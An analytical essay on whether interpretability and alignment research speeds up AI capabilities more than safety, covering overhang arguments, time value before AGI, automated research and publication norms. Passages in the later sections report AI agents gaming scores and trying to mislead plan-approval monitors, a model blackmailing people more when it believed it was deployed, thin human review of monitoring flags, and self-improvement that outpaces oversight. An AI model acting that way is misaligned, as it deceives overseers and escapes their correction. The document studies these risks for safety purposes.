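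Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, a gap between what existing technology can do and what people have got out of it. People would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt. Suppose avoiding RLHF adds three months to the early stage and takes one month off the late stage. AGI arrives two months later, but safety researchers are 5 points worse off (3 × 5 − 1 × 20). Christiano made the weaker claim that such effects cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of slowing down.

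### Conjecture's rebuttal

Conjecture, an AI company then working on alignment, replied to Christiano within weeks. The reply, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), argues that closing an overhang is no different from discovering new capabilities. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. A small circle of people around the game AI Dungeon used this technique for a few years before it became widely known. Labs then began training models to do it, which made the models significantly more capable. Conjecture thinks the delay before the technique became widely known slowed progress drastically.

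A critic asked why anyone should believe that. He also pointed out that Christiano had never denied that closing an overhang speeds up progress now. Christiano claimed that it makes later progress less abrupt, and nobody in the exchange had measured how much of the time lost early is regained later. The overhang argument is weakest when AGI is near. As another commenter observed, if an overhang is the only thing holding AGI back, closing it is plainly bad, because no later stage is left to protect.

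Conjecture also argued that early progress compounds, because under exponential growth a small early push becomes a large gap in capability later. That gap does grow, but the push brings every later milestone forward by the same amount of time. If capability doubles every 12 months, a discovery that raises it by 10% today brings a milestone forward by 12 × log₂(1.1), or about 1.7 months, whether the milestone is two years away or twenty. Several commenters made this objection and added that the supposedly small push in Conjecture's graph was about a full doubling, as much as everyone else achieves in a third or more of the remaining time.

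Conjecture's conclusion would follow if growth were faster than exponential. Suppose that capability, C, grows in proportion to its own square:

dC/dt = kC²

The curve then shoots up to infinity at a definite date. If that date is T months away, raising C by a fraction a today brings it forward by

T · a/(1 + a)

A 10% gain brings AGI forward by 2.2 months if it is two years away, and by almost 22 months if it is twenty years away. So if growth is of this kind, a discovery removes more time when AGI is distant. The formula is the same as the one for d when there is no capability lag and the speed-up a is permanent.

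Christiano had also said that someone would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. Conjecture replied that few people work at the cutting edge of machine learning, so even obvious ideas can go unused. It added that small accelerations would quickly add up if every alignment researcher excused them this way. If a hundred researchers each brought AGI three days closer, together they would bring it ten months closer.

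In the model with two delays, publishing a result now can, surprisingly, be worse than letting another team publish it later. Suppose AGI is 60 months away and another team would publish Result A in six months. Publishing it now makes AGI arrive at month 56 instead of month 57, which loses 10 points of ordinary work, but the result adds 44 points of safety progress instead of 39. Publishing now is therefore 5 points worse than letting the other team do it, although it is 4 points better than if nobody ever found the result.

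Result B, by contrast, scores −4.4 compared with never appearing, but publishing it now is 5.5 points better than leaving it for six months. If a finding is certain to appear soon, and both groups will have time to use it, publishing early only adds months in which both speed-ups apply. Whether those months help depends on which speed-up is larger, so the argument that someone else would have found it supports publishing Result B but not Result A.

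### Which months are worth the most

In a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord asked when people should do work that reduces existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. One reason to wait is that the form a threat will take is harder to predict the further away it is, so early researchers may work on the wrong problem or on something that others would have done anyway. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

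Other kinds of work are better done early. Recruiting researchers, improving one's own skills and correcting the direction of a field all bring more benefit when more time is left afterward, and Ord thought that doing them early could make the labor ten times as valuable. Serial depth, his term for work that must go through many stages in order, was another reason to start early, but he was least certain about this factor. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, far less than Soares's 25.

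When AGI arrives sooner, researchers lose the months at the end, when they can see the problem most clearly. Ord's first factor therefore makes a lost month a large loss however far away AGI was. Growth in the field makes the loss larger when AGI is far away. If the field grows by 20% a year, it will be 1.4 times its present size in two years and 6.2 times in ten, so researchers would do far more work in the last month before a distant AGI than in the last month before a near one.

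Diminishing returns have the opposite effect. Suppose the risk from AGI starts at 50% and each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The last year of work removes 4.5 percentage points if AGI is two years away, but only 0.7 if it is twenty years away. People who say that time is more valuable when AGI is near are assuming, usually without saying so, that diminishing returns outweigh growth.

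Bostrom finds cases in which losing time before AGI is good. His model divides the wait into the time until AGI is ready and a deliberate pause before developers deploy it fully. Since he expects the fastest safety progress in the first weeks and months of the pause, he thinks a small change in its length probably matters more than an equal change in the date when AGI is ready. When both lengths can vary, the best plan often shortens the first period. In one scenario where AGI would take five years to develop, the best plan at some levels of risk is to launch after 1.3 years.

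That result depends on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and assumes that a successful AGI would sharply reduce death rates. Each month of delay could therefore mean up to about 5 million more deaths. McAleese guesses that a year of safety work removes one percentage point of risk. At that rate, a month removes about 0.08 points, which is equivalent to saving nearly 7 million lives in a world of 8 billion people. The two figures are so close that a modest change in either guess would change whether the delay saves lives overall. Counting future generations would make reducing the risk much more valuable, but Bostrom leaves that analysis for later work.

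Bostrom's plan also needs developers to pause. Soares had argued against a similar idea, that researchers will have more to study and more help once AGI is close. He doubted they would have much time by then, because several groups would probably make the same discoveries at about the same time, most of the key insights would already be public, and security is poor enough that the rest could leak. He added that many new researchers can't speed up work that has to be done in sequence. If he is right and developers deploy AGI as soon as they have it, there won't be time for the burst of safety progress that Bostrom expects, and researchers will depend on the months before AGI.

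### If AGI is coming anyway

Even if AGI is certain to arrive, a finding can do harm by changing when it arrives, as Result B showed. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* argues that capability side effects may stop mattering if developers will deploy extremely powerful AI no matter what. That argument would make much of this dispute unnecessary if the arrival date didn't matter.

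Certainty that AGI will arrive also leaves the ratio of harm to benefit unchanged. Suppose there were a 30% chance that governments would prevent AGI. Safety progress would then matter only in the other 70% of cases, so every point gained or lost would be worth 0.7 times as much as if AGI were certain. Removing that chance would increase gains and losses in the same proportion, so no result would change sign.

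Once nothing can prevent AGI, a capability advance can no longer do one kind of harm. Before then, it might tip the balance towards building AGI, for example by attracting investment or making a ban harder to enforce. The argument also works when the system already exists and its operators urgently need to know what it is doing, which seems to be the case McKernon and Shovelain had in mind. But if AGI is two years away, the argument doesn't justify ignoring a debugging tool that developers will adopt next month.

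### The price of time in 2026

In September 2026, the head of a leading developer wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that if slowing down bought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and developers used that time for alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to know what to do with the time. He compared studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he thought current models were an almost endless source of insight.

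Anthropic's co-founder would spend the time on interpretability, testing and better day-to-day operations, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development.

Amodei is in effect saying that a month in 2026 is worth much more than a month in 2023, as Christiano's view would predict. He has seen models and safety results that outsiders haven't, so his opinion is some evidence. But he didn't measure the value of a year. He also runs a company that would lose ground by slowing down alone, and he says coordination would let developers take more time without giving up their commercial advantage. If he is roughly right, losing even a little time is worth avoiding. The five weeks estimated earlier for interpretability's share of the credit for Mamba would be 5–10% of the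 time he hopes to gain.

By November, Amodei was proposing legislation that included speed limits on AI systems building their own successors (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He doesn't think anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system, even with AI doing some of the safety research. America's lead over China is much shorter than the time he thinks necessary, so he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown.

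Amodei and Lifland agree that time is valuable now but disagree about how much of it safety requires. If safety work protects no one until it is finished, as in Soares's example, and finishing it takes ten years, one extra year may achieve nothing by itself. But if each finding lowers the risk a little, one extra year is worth having even if safety requires more.

### Results A and B with more expensive months

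To see how much the value of a month matters, suppose each lost month subtracts 20 points instead of 10 when AGI is at most 60 months away, and everything else stays the same.

| Months to AGI without the result (T) | A: original | A: lost months cost double | B: original | B: lost months cost double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | +12 | +12 | −10.9 | −21.8 |
| 60 | +4 | −36 | −4.4 | −48 |
| 120 | −46 | −46 | +50.2 | +50.2 |

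Result A is now harmful at 60 months. It doesn't take a doubling to do this. Safety researchers gain 44 points there and lose 40, so any increase in the price of more than 10% is enough. At 24 months Result A is still worth +12, and no price could change that, because AGI arrives before developers have used the result and no months are lost. The commenter who thought a superposition solution becomes more positive as AGI approaches could therefore accept that late months are precious. But the solution would have to appear later to be safe, with AGI less than about 46 months away instead of 65. (Because the price drops back abruptly after 60 months, Result A also becomes slightly positive between 60 and 65 months. A gradual change in price could remove this.)

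Result B gets worse at both earlier dates, which supports the claim that capability-enabling results are more dangerous when AGI is near. With the same probabilities as before (0.40, 0.35 and 0.25), its average falls from +6.7 to −13.0, and Result A's falls from −5.3 to −19.3. The discoverer should now withhold both results, whereas she should have published Result B when every lost month did equal harm.

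Counting only lost months double is different from doubling the value of all safety progress when AGI is near. If every point counted double at 24 and 60 months, gains would grow along with losses, and Result A would be worth +8 at 60 months, not −36. Diminishing returns raise the value of every extra point in this way. Giving more weight to lost months alone makes sense if those months would have been unusually productive, for instance because researchers would have had the best models to study.

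The price matters at distant dates too. If each lost month costs w times the ordinary amount at every date, and both groups are already using the result, then each extra month of T changes the net effect by

c(s − wg)/(1 + g)

When AGI is far away, a result is beneficial only if s exceeds w times g, so it is no longer enough for s to be larger than g. With w = 2, Result B's speed-ups of 20% and 10% exactly cancel, and its net effect stays at −48 however long the wait. A growing field could make w this high, because the last months before a distant AGI would contain the most work.

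With w = 0.5, Result A's speed-ups cancel instead, so the result stays at +24 however far away AGI is. This value of w would be right if the months lost were mostly early ones with weak models, as Christiano thought they were for RLHF. It is harder to defend for Result A, because a permanent 20% speed-up shortens the late stages of development as well as the early ones.

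## What changes when AI systems do the research

If AI systems take over some of the research, the lags estimated in earlier sections will shrink. Suppose a result needs 24 months of work at the human pace before anyone can use it, and AI systems triple that pace a year after publication. The second half of the work then takes four months, so the lag is 16 months. But automation also brings AGI closer, so a shorter safety lag doesn't guarantee that a result will be useful in time.

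The slowest step limits how far a lag can shrink. If AI makes a fraction p of the work k times as fast and people do the rest at their usual pace, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up research. If people must still do a tenth of the work, the job can never go more than ten times as fast, however fast the AI is. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already met this limit, because people can't review code as fast as its Claude models write it.

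### Results A and B at three times the pace

With AGI 60 months away, Result A scored +4 and Result B −4.4. Suppose AI makes all research three times as fast. AGI is now 20 months away, Result A's safety lag falls from 12 months to 4, and its capability lag falls from 36 to 12. Result A brings AGI forward by 1.3 months, which leaves safety researchers 14.7 months to use it before AGI arrives. They gain 14.7 points and lose 13.3, for a net effect of +1.3. Every length of time in the formula is a third of what it was, so the net effect is too, and its sign stays the same.

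Speeding up only one of the lags can change the sign:

| What becomes three times as fast | A: net effect | B: net effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (AGI 60 months away) | +4 | −4.4 |
| Progress to AGI and both lags | +1.3 | −1.5 |
| Progress to AGI and the capability lag only | −6.7 | −14.5 |
| Progress to AGI and the safety lag only | +16 | +7.3 |

(Ordinary safety work stays at 10 points a month here. Tripling it would triple the last three rows without changing any sign.)

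Result A becomes harmful if only developers learn to apply findings faster, and Result B becomes beneficial if only safety researchers do. A forecast that AI will speed up research is therefore little help in deciding whether to welcome a result, unless it also covers whose use of the result will speed up more.

### Automated alignment research

The best evidence on the safety side is an August 2026 experiment from Anthropic's fellowship program. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to train the failure out of a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and saw the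 score, but never the test questions, before trying again.

The score for each safety test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed over three to five tests. This mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so they couldn't succeed by doing well on a single test. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents didn't know about. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the original size.

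Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

The contest between the researchers and the agents wasn't fair. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. The check for damage to the model's general abilities was also loose. Every method passed, although instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. But agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, and that finding doesn't depend on the contest being fair.

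On jailbreaks, the agents combined ordinary training with edits to a direction in the model's activations that controls whether the model refuses a request. Interpretability researchers had described this direction in 2024. An agent that reads new papers could try such a finding on a safety problem the day the paper appears, so the safety lag may already be close to zero for problems with a good test and quick feedback.

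Nobody has a good test for hidden goals. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

### Automated interpretability

Independent tests of AI systems doing interpretability have had weaker results. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 84 small transformers whose circuits were known by design. They told the agent which parts made up a circuit, and it had to work out what each part did by observing it, forming a hypothesis and testing the hypothesis by interfering with the part.

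The best agent chose the right type of function for 79% of the parts, but there were only five types, and always picking the most common one would have been right 44% of the time. Another agent described the circuit's overall task correctly 83% of the time. The agents' written descriptions scored at most 0.59 out of 1. Agents using stronger models usually had sensible hypotheses but often failed to test them properly. With GPT-5.4, for example, only 52% of attempts to run code finished without an error.

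Testing agents on circuits people have already explained is less reliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent repeat six published analyses, and its answers looked competitive with the experts'. But the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, showed signs of having memorized at least one analysis and could guess others from superficial clues. The experts weren't always right either. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but that token got the most attention in only 42% of the cases Haklay and colleagues checked. Letting the agent design its own experiments gave no consistent advantage over giving the same model a fixed set of results.

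*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports no clear gain from giving agents activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Newer models may do better, but so far there is little evidence that automation has shortened the safety lag of a result like a solution to superposition.

### AI-led research on capabilities

Developers report faster change in their research as a whole. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

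However, the share of the work that AI does doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's August risk report, AI had made the company's research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast. The threefold speed-up in the table is therefore greater than Anthropic claims.

Gains on particular tasks have been much larger. Tom's Hardware described an internal Anthropic test in which models had to make training code run faster. Their speedup rose from roughly threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Anthropic also reported that models suggested a better next research step than a person had in 64% of 129 cases, but it had selected those cases because the person's choice left room for improvement. It did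 not publish an estimate of how much recent capability gain came from AI doing research and how much came from extra computing power, data and human work.

In an outside review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) said the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of its models, but METR thought the results were little evidence of the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately. This doesn't mean that the true speed-up is smaller than Anthropic thinks. METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

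It is even harder to determine whether automation helps capabilities more than safety. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data may not show this, and they propose new measures. In one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research but about 12% of the portion that went to AI-driven research. If AI-driven research used a fraction a of this computing power, it used 0.12a/0.06 = 2a of the safety share and 0.88a/0.94, or about 0.94a, of the rest. By this measure, safety research was about twice as AI-driven as other research. That is mildly encouraging, but it covers one week at one company, and Anthropic calls computing power an imperfect measure of attention to safety.

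### Which work still needs serial time

Automation could supply an enormous number of researchers, but a project may not be able to use them all. Economic models of automated research usually assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, argues that this is implausible. In his account,

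effective research = the smaller of (research inputs available, research inputs that can be used at once)

Parallelization technology, as he calls it, determines the second quantity. It includes anything that helps researchers divide up work and combine the results, such as software for coordinating agents. A project that can use only 1,000 agents at once gains nothing from having 10,000.

Trammell describes three possibilities once AI research is automated. If parallelization technology improves as fast as the supply of research grows, progress can accelerate as the usual models predict. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, progress accelerates less sharply. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the rate of growth without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which is most likely. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger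 groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period and observing when extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

In the August experiment, 98% of the agents' methods on flattery used the same basic approach, which may be a sign of such duplication. The agents closed 23.3% of the gap with a shared forum and 17.1% without it, so sharing results seemed to help, but Chen and colleagues ran each version only once. They found no sign that a wider variety of ideas led to higher scores.

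Agents can explain the parts of a circuit in parallel, just as they can label features or build probes, and both teams that tested circuit explanation had their agents study each part separately. Finding a better way to break a network into parts is more serial. Suppose it takes eight successive rounds, each with six weeks of training and testing and two weeks of thinking, for a total of 64 weeks. Agents that think instantly would cut this to 48 weeks, but adding more agents would not cut it further unless experiments also became faster. The serial time that Soares wanted to protect would then be spent mostly on waiting for experiments rather than on human thought.

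Capability work has the same limit. Engineers who use Result A to design a new architecture have to test it at one size before they risk a larger one, while safety researchers could set thousands of agents to search the inventory at once. Automation would then mainly shorten the safety lag, as in the last row of the table, and make Result A better for safety. For Result B, automation could mainly shorten the capability lag, because developers would see almost immediately whether the tool fixed a training run, but safety researchers would need long experiments to learn whether it detects hidden goals. If these guesses are right, automation makes each of the opposed claims about timing more accurate for one kind of result.

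### AI systems that read their own internals

An AI system that does interpretability research might also learn how to improve itself. A pseudonymous 2023 post, *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, gave this warning after OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2. In the post's example, researchers worked out how a small transformer did modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, and found an algorithm far more roundabout than the few lines of code that do the same job. An AGI might work out the algorithms in its own network, replace parts of the network with code, and then keep improving the code without expensive training, so a shortage of computing power would no longer hold it back.

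The writer thought laboratories should never let an AI system look at its own parameters, but approved of using 2023 models to automate interpretability. The argument assumes that much of intelligence can be rewritten as efficient code, which the writer called "maybe my shakiest hypothesis". One commenter thought arithmetic was a special case, because perception and planning depend on a huge number of learned associations that a network already stores about as efficiently as anything could. Another commenter thought the danger was removing people from the process. The writer replied that self-improvement might be too fast for people to follow.

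The model with two delays leaves this danger out because its net effect counts only safety progress made before AGI arrives. The post predicts that AGI will be better than humans in most domains before it can rewrite itself. Someone who accepts the argument should be more worried about a full solution to superposition than Result A's score suggests, because a complete inventory of its own concepts would help an AGI rewrite itself.

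The main reason to automate interpretability anyway is that developers are automating everything else. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the question of whether models can help alignment researchers as much as they help the people building new models. If laboratories banned AI from interpretability but not from capability work, only the capability lag would shrink, and the table shows that both results do harm in that case. A commenter on *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* agreed that using AI systems to interpret other AI systems would lead towards automated AI research, but thought this might be inevitable.

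Researchers now let AI agents use probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit-finding tools. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes models that an AI system designs for other AI systems, rather than people, to understand. In the two circuit studies, though, the agents examined smaller models, not themselves, and nobody turned a language model into ordinary code.

AI systems have come closer to improving their successors through ordinary training. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct the behavior of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. A ban on AI systems reading their own parameters wouldn't have prevented this, because Sonnet 5 could only write training data.

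### Whether to wait for better AI researchers

If AI will soon do interpretability research much faster, it might be better to postpone that research until then. Chen and colleagues' agents cost roughly $4 an hour, while the human researchers earned $150.

Suppose a project would take people 36 months, and two years from now AI can do such work ten times as fast. If everyone waits for the AI, the project finishes after 24 + 3.6 = 27.6 months. If people start now and leave the last 12 months' worth of work to AI, it finishes after 24 + 1.2 = 25.2 months, so their two years of work bring the result forward by only 2.4 months.

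But suppose that 12 of the 36 months are experiments that AI can't speed up. People who wait will then finish after 24 + 12 + 2.4 = 38.4 months. People who start now and can do those experiments first will still finish after 25.2 months, more than a year earlier. If AGI arrives at month 30, only the people who started now will have a result in time. It makes sense to leave feature labeling to later AI systems, but not research that needs many rounds of slow experiments.

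People also need to prepare ways to check what the AI systems find. Suppose agents propose 1,000 detectors for deception, of which 50 work, and a test passes 90% of those that work and 10% of those that don't. The test would pass 45 working detectors and 95 faulty ones. More agents would produce more of both, so only a better test would increase the chance that a passing detector works.

Better tests need cases with known answers, such as Khan and colleagues' transformers or models in which researchers have planted a hidden goal. Haklay and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need an expert's answer. If an agent claims that two parts of a network do the same job, swapping them should barely change the output. Passing this check would show that the parts are interchangeable, but the agent could still have misdescribed what they do.

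AI systems that do research may not be honest. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had retested the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but some had tried to mislead the system that approved their plans. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. However, the monitor that looked for cheating ran on the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so it might share their blind spots. Trammell similarly argues that copies of one model have highly correlated biases in automated research generally.

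Developers also can't assume that an audit before release will identify an untrustworthy AI researcher. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its audits hadn't revealed such severe misalignment. Automated research also relies on teams of agents, which Anthropic has found produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do.

People can check only a small part of this work. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and sends about 50 of them to human reviewers, or one in 2,000. Developers can check their work more easily, since they can time a piece of training code and see whether it got faster. If Result B's 36-month safety lag includes 12 months of human checks that can't go any faster, tripling the pace of everything else shortens the lag only to 24/3 + 12 = 20 months, which is still longer than the 18.5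 months AGI would take to arrive.

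## Choosing what to study and whom to tell

A researcher's choice of what to study and whom to tell affects how soon her work helps safety and how much it speeds up capabilities. If she builds a detector instead of studying why transformers work so well, her work will probably help safety sooner and speed up capabilities less. If she sends her result to thirty colleagues instead of publishing it, engineers may take years longer to find it, but so will many safety researchers.

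### Six kinds of result

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan roughly ranked results by risk. They considered foundational insights the riskiest, because these can lead to major changes in architecture or training. They thought probes carried less risk, and the discovery of one more circuit in a model carried very little. The table below covers more kinds of result and two dates. Every entry is a judgment based on the lags estimated earlier or, where there are none, on guesswork.

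| Result | Who uses it first | Larger speed-up | AGI in two years | AGI in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another circuit in a known model | Probably nobody | Both near zero | No effect | Helps slightly |
| Probe for deception | Safety researchers | Safety | Helps | Helps, until models learn to evade it |
| Tool for reading a model's values | Unclear | Safety | Little effect | Helps |
| Superposition solution | Too close to call | Probably capabilities | Little effect | Probably harms |
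| Architectural insight | Developers | Capabilities | Little effect | Harms |
| Location of a model's search process | Unclear | Unclear, both large | Helps if people can redirect the search at once | Could go either way |

The row on values follows McKernon and Shovelain's *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, which argues that reading an AI's values is much safer than reading its plans. A developer could feed readable plans back into the system to make it plan better. But nobody has a good test for hidden goals, so a tool for reading values would take years to become trustworthy and would probably come too late for an AGI two years away.

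The last row is the hardest to judge. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has suggested that a capable model may contain a general search process, which looks for ways to reach whatever goal it is given. If researchers could find that process, they might be able to replace its goal with one that people want, which would solve a large part of alignment. Finding the process would also show developers which part of the model to enlarge. Until researchers can redirect the process as well as find it, the result is more useful to developers than to safety researchers. Nobody has shown that models contain such a separable process.

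A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post doubted that anyone could fill in such a table for deep insights. They argued that neural network theory has no separate branches for building a strong AGI and for aiming it, just as quantum mechanics has none for bombs and reactors, so people would learn which of the two an insight helped more only years after its publication. That seems right for the bottom three rows but is less convincing for probes, because a detector's purpose is obvious.

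The capability speed-ups may also grow. Most advances have come from engineers trying changes and keeping what worked. A commenter on Nate Soares's *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) relayed the worry that larger models make this tinkering more expensive, which could lead engineers to look to interpretability for ideas.

### Rules for choosing a topic

McKernon and Shovelain first suggest working on a safety topic that has no use in capabilities. For people who stay in interpretability, they recommend methods that explain models to humans over methods that explain them to other AI systems, and detailed studies of one small model over general theories. They are unsure about symbol grounding, which means tying a model's internal symbols to the things they stand for. It might let people specify human values, but it might also remove a limit on what models can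 do.

These rules all aim to keep the capability speed-up small. That makes sense if AGI is ten years away, because whether an advance helps or harms safety then depends on whether it speeds up safety or capabilities more. If AGI is two years away, the delay before research has an effect matters more, and a topic can be safe to study but still produce nothing in time.

Also in 2023, Nicholas Kross proposed rules of thumb based on whether a project gives people more control over an AI system. Kross counts a project as dangerous if it improves understanding of a model's thinking without providing a reliable way to change it, or if it makes powerful models cheaper to train. Under these rules, a project that helps people steer a model is less dangerous.

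A deception probe does badly under the first of these rules because it only observes. Yet it hardly helps engineers, and if it detects deception, a company can decide not to release the model. This requires no new science, so the company can do it even if AGI is close. Steering does well under Kross's rules, but Neel Nanda expected interpretability-assisted training to boost capabilities as easily as alignment. Whether an advance gives people control over a model is a better guide when AGI is far away, because researchers then have time to turn a better understanding of the model into a way of changing it, and developers have time to exploit that understanding if researchers don't.

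The commenter who thought a solution to superposition becomes more positive as AGI approaches wanted researchers to do targeted work. A targeted project doesn't need an immediate use, but any eventual use should predictably be for alignment. The researcher would also report only the findings that bear on the chosen problem. Another participant replied that targeted methods can solve only the problems they target, while ambitious ones may help with problems nobody knew existed. This objection is stronger if AGI is ten years away, because there is time for unexpected problems to appear and for narrow tools to stop working. With two years left, a targeted project is close to ideal because it can benefit safety soon and gives engineers little they could use to improve capabilities.

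Nanda's team makes a similar distinction, but its aim is to avoid wasting time, and capability side effects play no part in it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, focused projects start from a safety problem and a measurable task, while exploratory projects start from curiosity. The team limits exploration, ideally to two weeks, and then looks for a task that would confirm the insight.

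A strict ban on exploration would have blocked some useful safety research. The steering work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when researchers at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. It blackmailed people more often. The researchers had no measurable goal at that stage, but the project became the clearest case so far of interpretability helping an audit. However, they were exploring how a new model might misbehave, which carries much less risk than exploring why transformers are efficient. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes pure mechanistic interpretability as a bet that understanding will "eventually pay off in ways you can't specify in advance", which means nobody can specify in advance who will benefit.

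Potts recommends nearly the opposite of targeting. He wants researchers to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement and to learn from the analyses behind past innovations. His examples include better attention mechanisms, so following this advice would tend to increase the capability speed-up.

Casper and Nanda both thought that work too dangerous to publish is usually not worth doing. Casper added that anyone who does such work should have no stake in the profits. Nanda cared most about what the field rewards, and said he would be sad if researchers gained status by making models better. A researcher who decides before starting whether a project is too dangerous avoids having to keep the results secret, but she has to guess what she will find.

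Wiblin says Nanda has since moved from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". If the field follows him, researchers will less often have serious doubts about whether to publish a result, because medium-sized successes such as probes reveal little about how to build a better model.

### Four audiences

Hobbhahn and Chan proposed sharing riskier research with a smaller audience. The smallest is a trusted circle that reads a private draft. The next is the readership of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which they thought had a higher proportion of people who care about alignment than any other public venue. Posting on arXiv, where researchers share papers before peer review, brings in academics. A top conference reaches the widest audience, most of whom care more about improving AI than about alignment.

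It is hard to share a result with one of these audiences without it reaching the others. Nanda's study of how a small network learns modular arithmetic spread widely among academics after his Twitter thread about it went viral. Only sharing within the trusted circle does anything to keep a result from engineers.

What a circle costs depends on how much of the safety benefit it keeps. Call that share q. If nobody outside the circle uses the result, AGI arrives on its original date, and once the safety lag has passed

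Net effect = q·c·s·(T − Ls)

This example uses Result A, which has a 12-month safety lag and a 36-month capability lag, and assumes the circle keeps 40% of the safety speed-up. In the third column, the circle compromises by publishing after three years, so other safety researchers start using the result at month 48 and developers at month 72.

| Months to AGI without the result (T) | Published at once | Circle for three years, then published | Circle only |
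|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | +12 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| 60 | +4 | +26.4 | +19.2 |
| 120 | −46 | −1.6 | +43.2 |

Publishing at once is better than keeping the result in the circle, but only if AGI is less than about 48 months away. In the two-year case, secrecy loses 60% of the benefit and prevents no harm, because developers would have been too slow anyway. In the ten-year case, three years of secrecy removes nearly all the harm.

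Result B is different because developers adopt it within a year. With AGI two years away, publishing it scores −10.9, while keeping it secret within a circle scores 0. For a misuse probe that doesn't speed up capabilities, secrecy can only reduce its value, no matter when AGI arrives.

Much of the argument about openness depends on q. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar topics, which suggests a high q. If q is 80%, the circle scores +9.6 in the two-year case and secrecy loses very little of the benefit. People who think tools improve mainly through wide use believe q is low.

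### Soares's closed network

Soares proposed a network across organizations whose members would share findings freely among themselves and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. In 2023 he didn't want the whole field to close, because he guessed that it was nowhere near insights that would significantly improve capabilities and thought closure would slow its growth. But he expected a successful field to run into serious capability improvements before it made AI safe, and said researchers would need to go private before reaching those improvements.

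His trigger for secrecy is the field's success, which may not track how close AGI is. An insight that inspires new architectures takes at least two years or so to reach frontier systems. If researchers start keeping such insights secret only when AGI is two years away, they will already have published the ones that could do damage. Debugging tools act faster, so developers can use them right up until AGI arrives. A network that closes late would therefore prevent fast-acting harms, but not those from new architectures.

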